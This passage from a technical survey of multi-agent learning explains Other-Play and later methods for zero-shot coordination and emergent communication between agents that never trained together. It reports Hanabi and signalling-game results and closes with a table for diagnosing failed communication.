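That method was Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practising together first. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A team that trains together settles on one of the nine and gets 1. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They should both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can single out without an agreement.

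Other-Play finds such choices by training each agent with a partner whose view of the game it has randomly relabelled. Training raises the average reward over these relabellings:

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the set of relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward, and $|\Phi|$ is its size. In practice, every agent gets its own random relabelling in each episode, so a convention like "always the third lever" stops working. The designer has to supply $\Phi$.

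In the card game Hanabi, where the colours are interchangeable, Hu and colleagues trained twelve models per method. The maximum score is 25.

| Training | With own partner | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ, so they would not have revealed the problem. The prediction task alone worked better than Other-Play alone, apparently because it led agents to act on facts about the cards. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points playing with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained by self-play.

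### Giving strangers a reason to choose the same code

Other-Play can't create a language out of interchangeable symbols. If sending a message carries no penalty and any symbol could stand for anything, relabelling the symbols removes all their information, and the listener can only guess. Agents that haven't trained together can communicate only if something in their environment makes one code better than the others.

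*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) makes some goals more common than others and some messages take more energy to send, as when a robot signals by moving its limbs. The best code then uses the lowest-energy message for the most common goal, the next lowest for the next most common, and so on. The method also finds the relabellings itself. It trains several teams, looks for relabellings that turn one team's policy into another's, retrains with Other-Play on those, and repeats until teams do as well with strangers as with their own partners.

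The hardest task had five goals and 17 messages, many of them equally costly. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.95 with their own partners and 0.24 with partners they had not trained with, while agents trained by the new method scored 0.93 with both. The table shows the new method's scores with unfamiliar partners when Bullard and colleagues removed one or both conditions.

| | Goals equally common | Some goals more common |
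|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Always guessing the commonest goal | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Neither condition is enough alone. However, the task was tiny and the networks had a single layer. In the earlier *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), Bullard and colleagues tried the same idea on simulated bodies that gestured with their joints. An observer trained on some senders and then watched new ones express ten intentions. When it saw the full movements, its accuracy was mostly little better than the 34% it could get by always naming the most common intention, though it reached 56% when the senders had first learned to use little energy. When it saw only the energy each gesture used, it reached up to 61%. The senders had partly ordered their gestures by energy, but the observer had trouble discovering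 that energy was the relevant feature.

Recent work relies on resemblance instead of cost. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), Kim trained separate groups of agents to communicate through line sketches of images. Larger groups were better at understanding sketches from unfamiliar groups, and their sketches looked more like the images. Hu and colleagues had tried training populations in Hanabi, without success. The difference is plausible because a large group that uses arbitrary symbols still has to pick one of many equally good codes, whereas a drawing that looks like its subject works for every group.

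*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses situations in which nothing distinguishes the options, such as two players who must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops them from relying on an arbitrary convention, such as always choosing green, but gives them no other way to settle on the same card. The paper's method shows each agent a map of where its partner's network was attending one step earlier, and trains both agents to attend to relevant objects. This method had the best cross-play scores in the card game and in two larger tasks. The map is in effect a channel whose code is fixed in advance, because each place on the map stands for a place in the scene.

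Benintendi and colleagues also report that the best cross-play between runs in Hanabi comes from a standard method with an unusually large bonus for randomness. This may not carry over to invented codes, whose symbols have no literal meaning. A hint in Hanabi names a colour or a number, so agents without conventions can fall back on that. Eccles and colleagues also found that bonuses for randomness push speakers towards noise.

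### From symptom to cause

The table gives the likeliest explanation of each bad result for each of the three routes.

| Result | Shared network or critic | Gradients between agents | Correct answers or human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward no higher than without a channel | No useful pattern has appeared yet for sharing to spread | Speaker and listener started too close to zero, or a long task makes the gradients unstable | The listener can't turn a correct message into the right actions |
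| Messages carry information but listeners don't react | Messages echo the layers that choose actions | The listener can already see what the message reports | The labels describe facts that the task doesn't need |
| Low symmetry, or failure with a copy | The network uses an agent index, or groups have separate networks | Each speaker has adapted to its own listener | The labels cover the answers but not the messages |
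| High symmetry but little information | Shared weights guarantee the score | Messages vary too little around a common value | The target messages are too coarse |
| Reward falls with discrete messages | Training used real-valued messages | Decimal places carry information | Agents send vectors that resemble sentences, not words |
| Reward falls with strangers | Each run chose its own code | Each run chose its own code | Runs used different labels, or their language has drifted |
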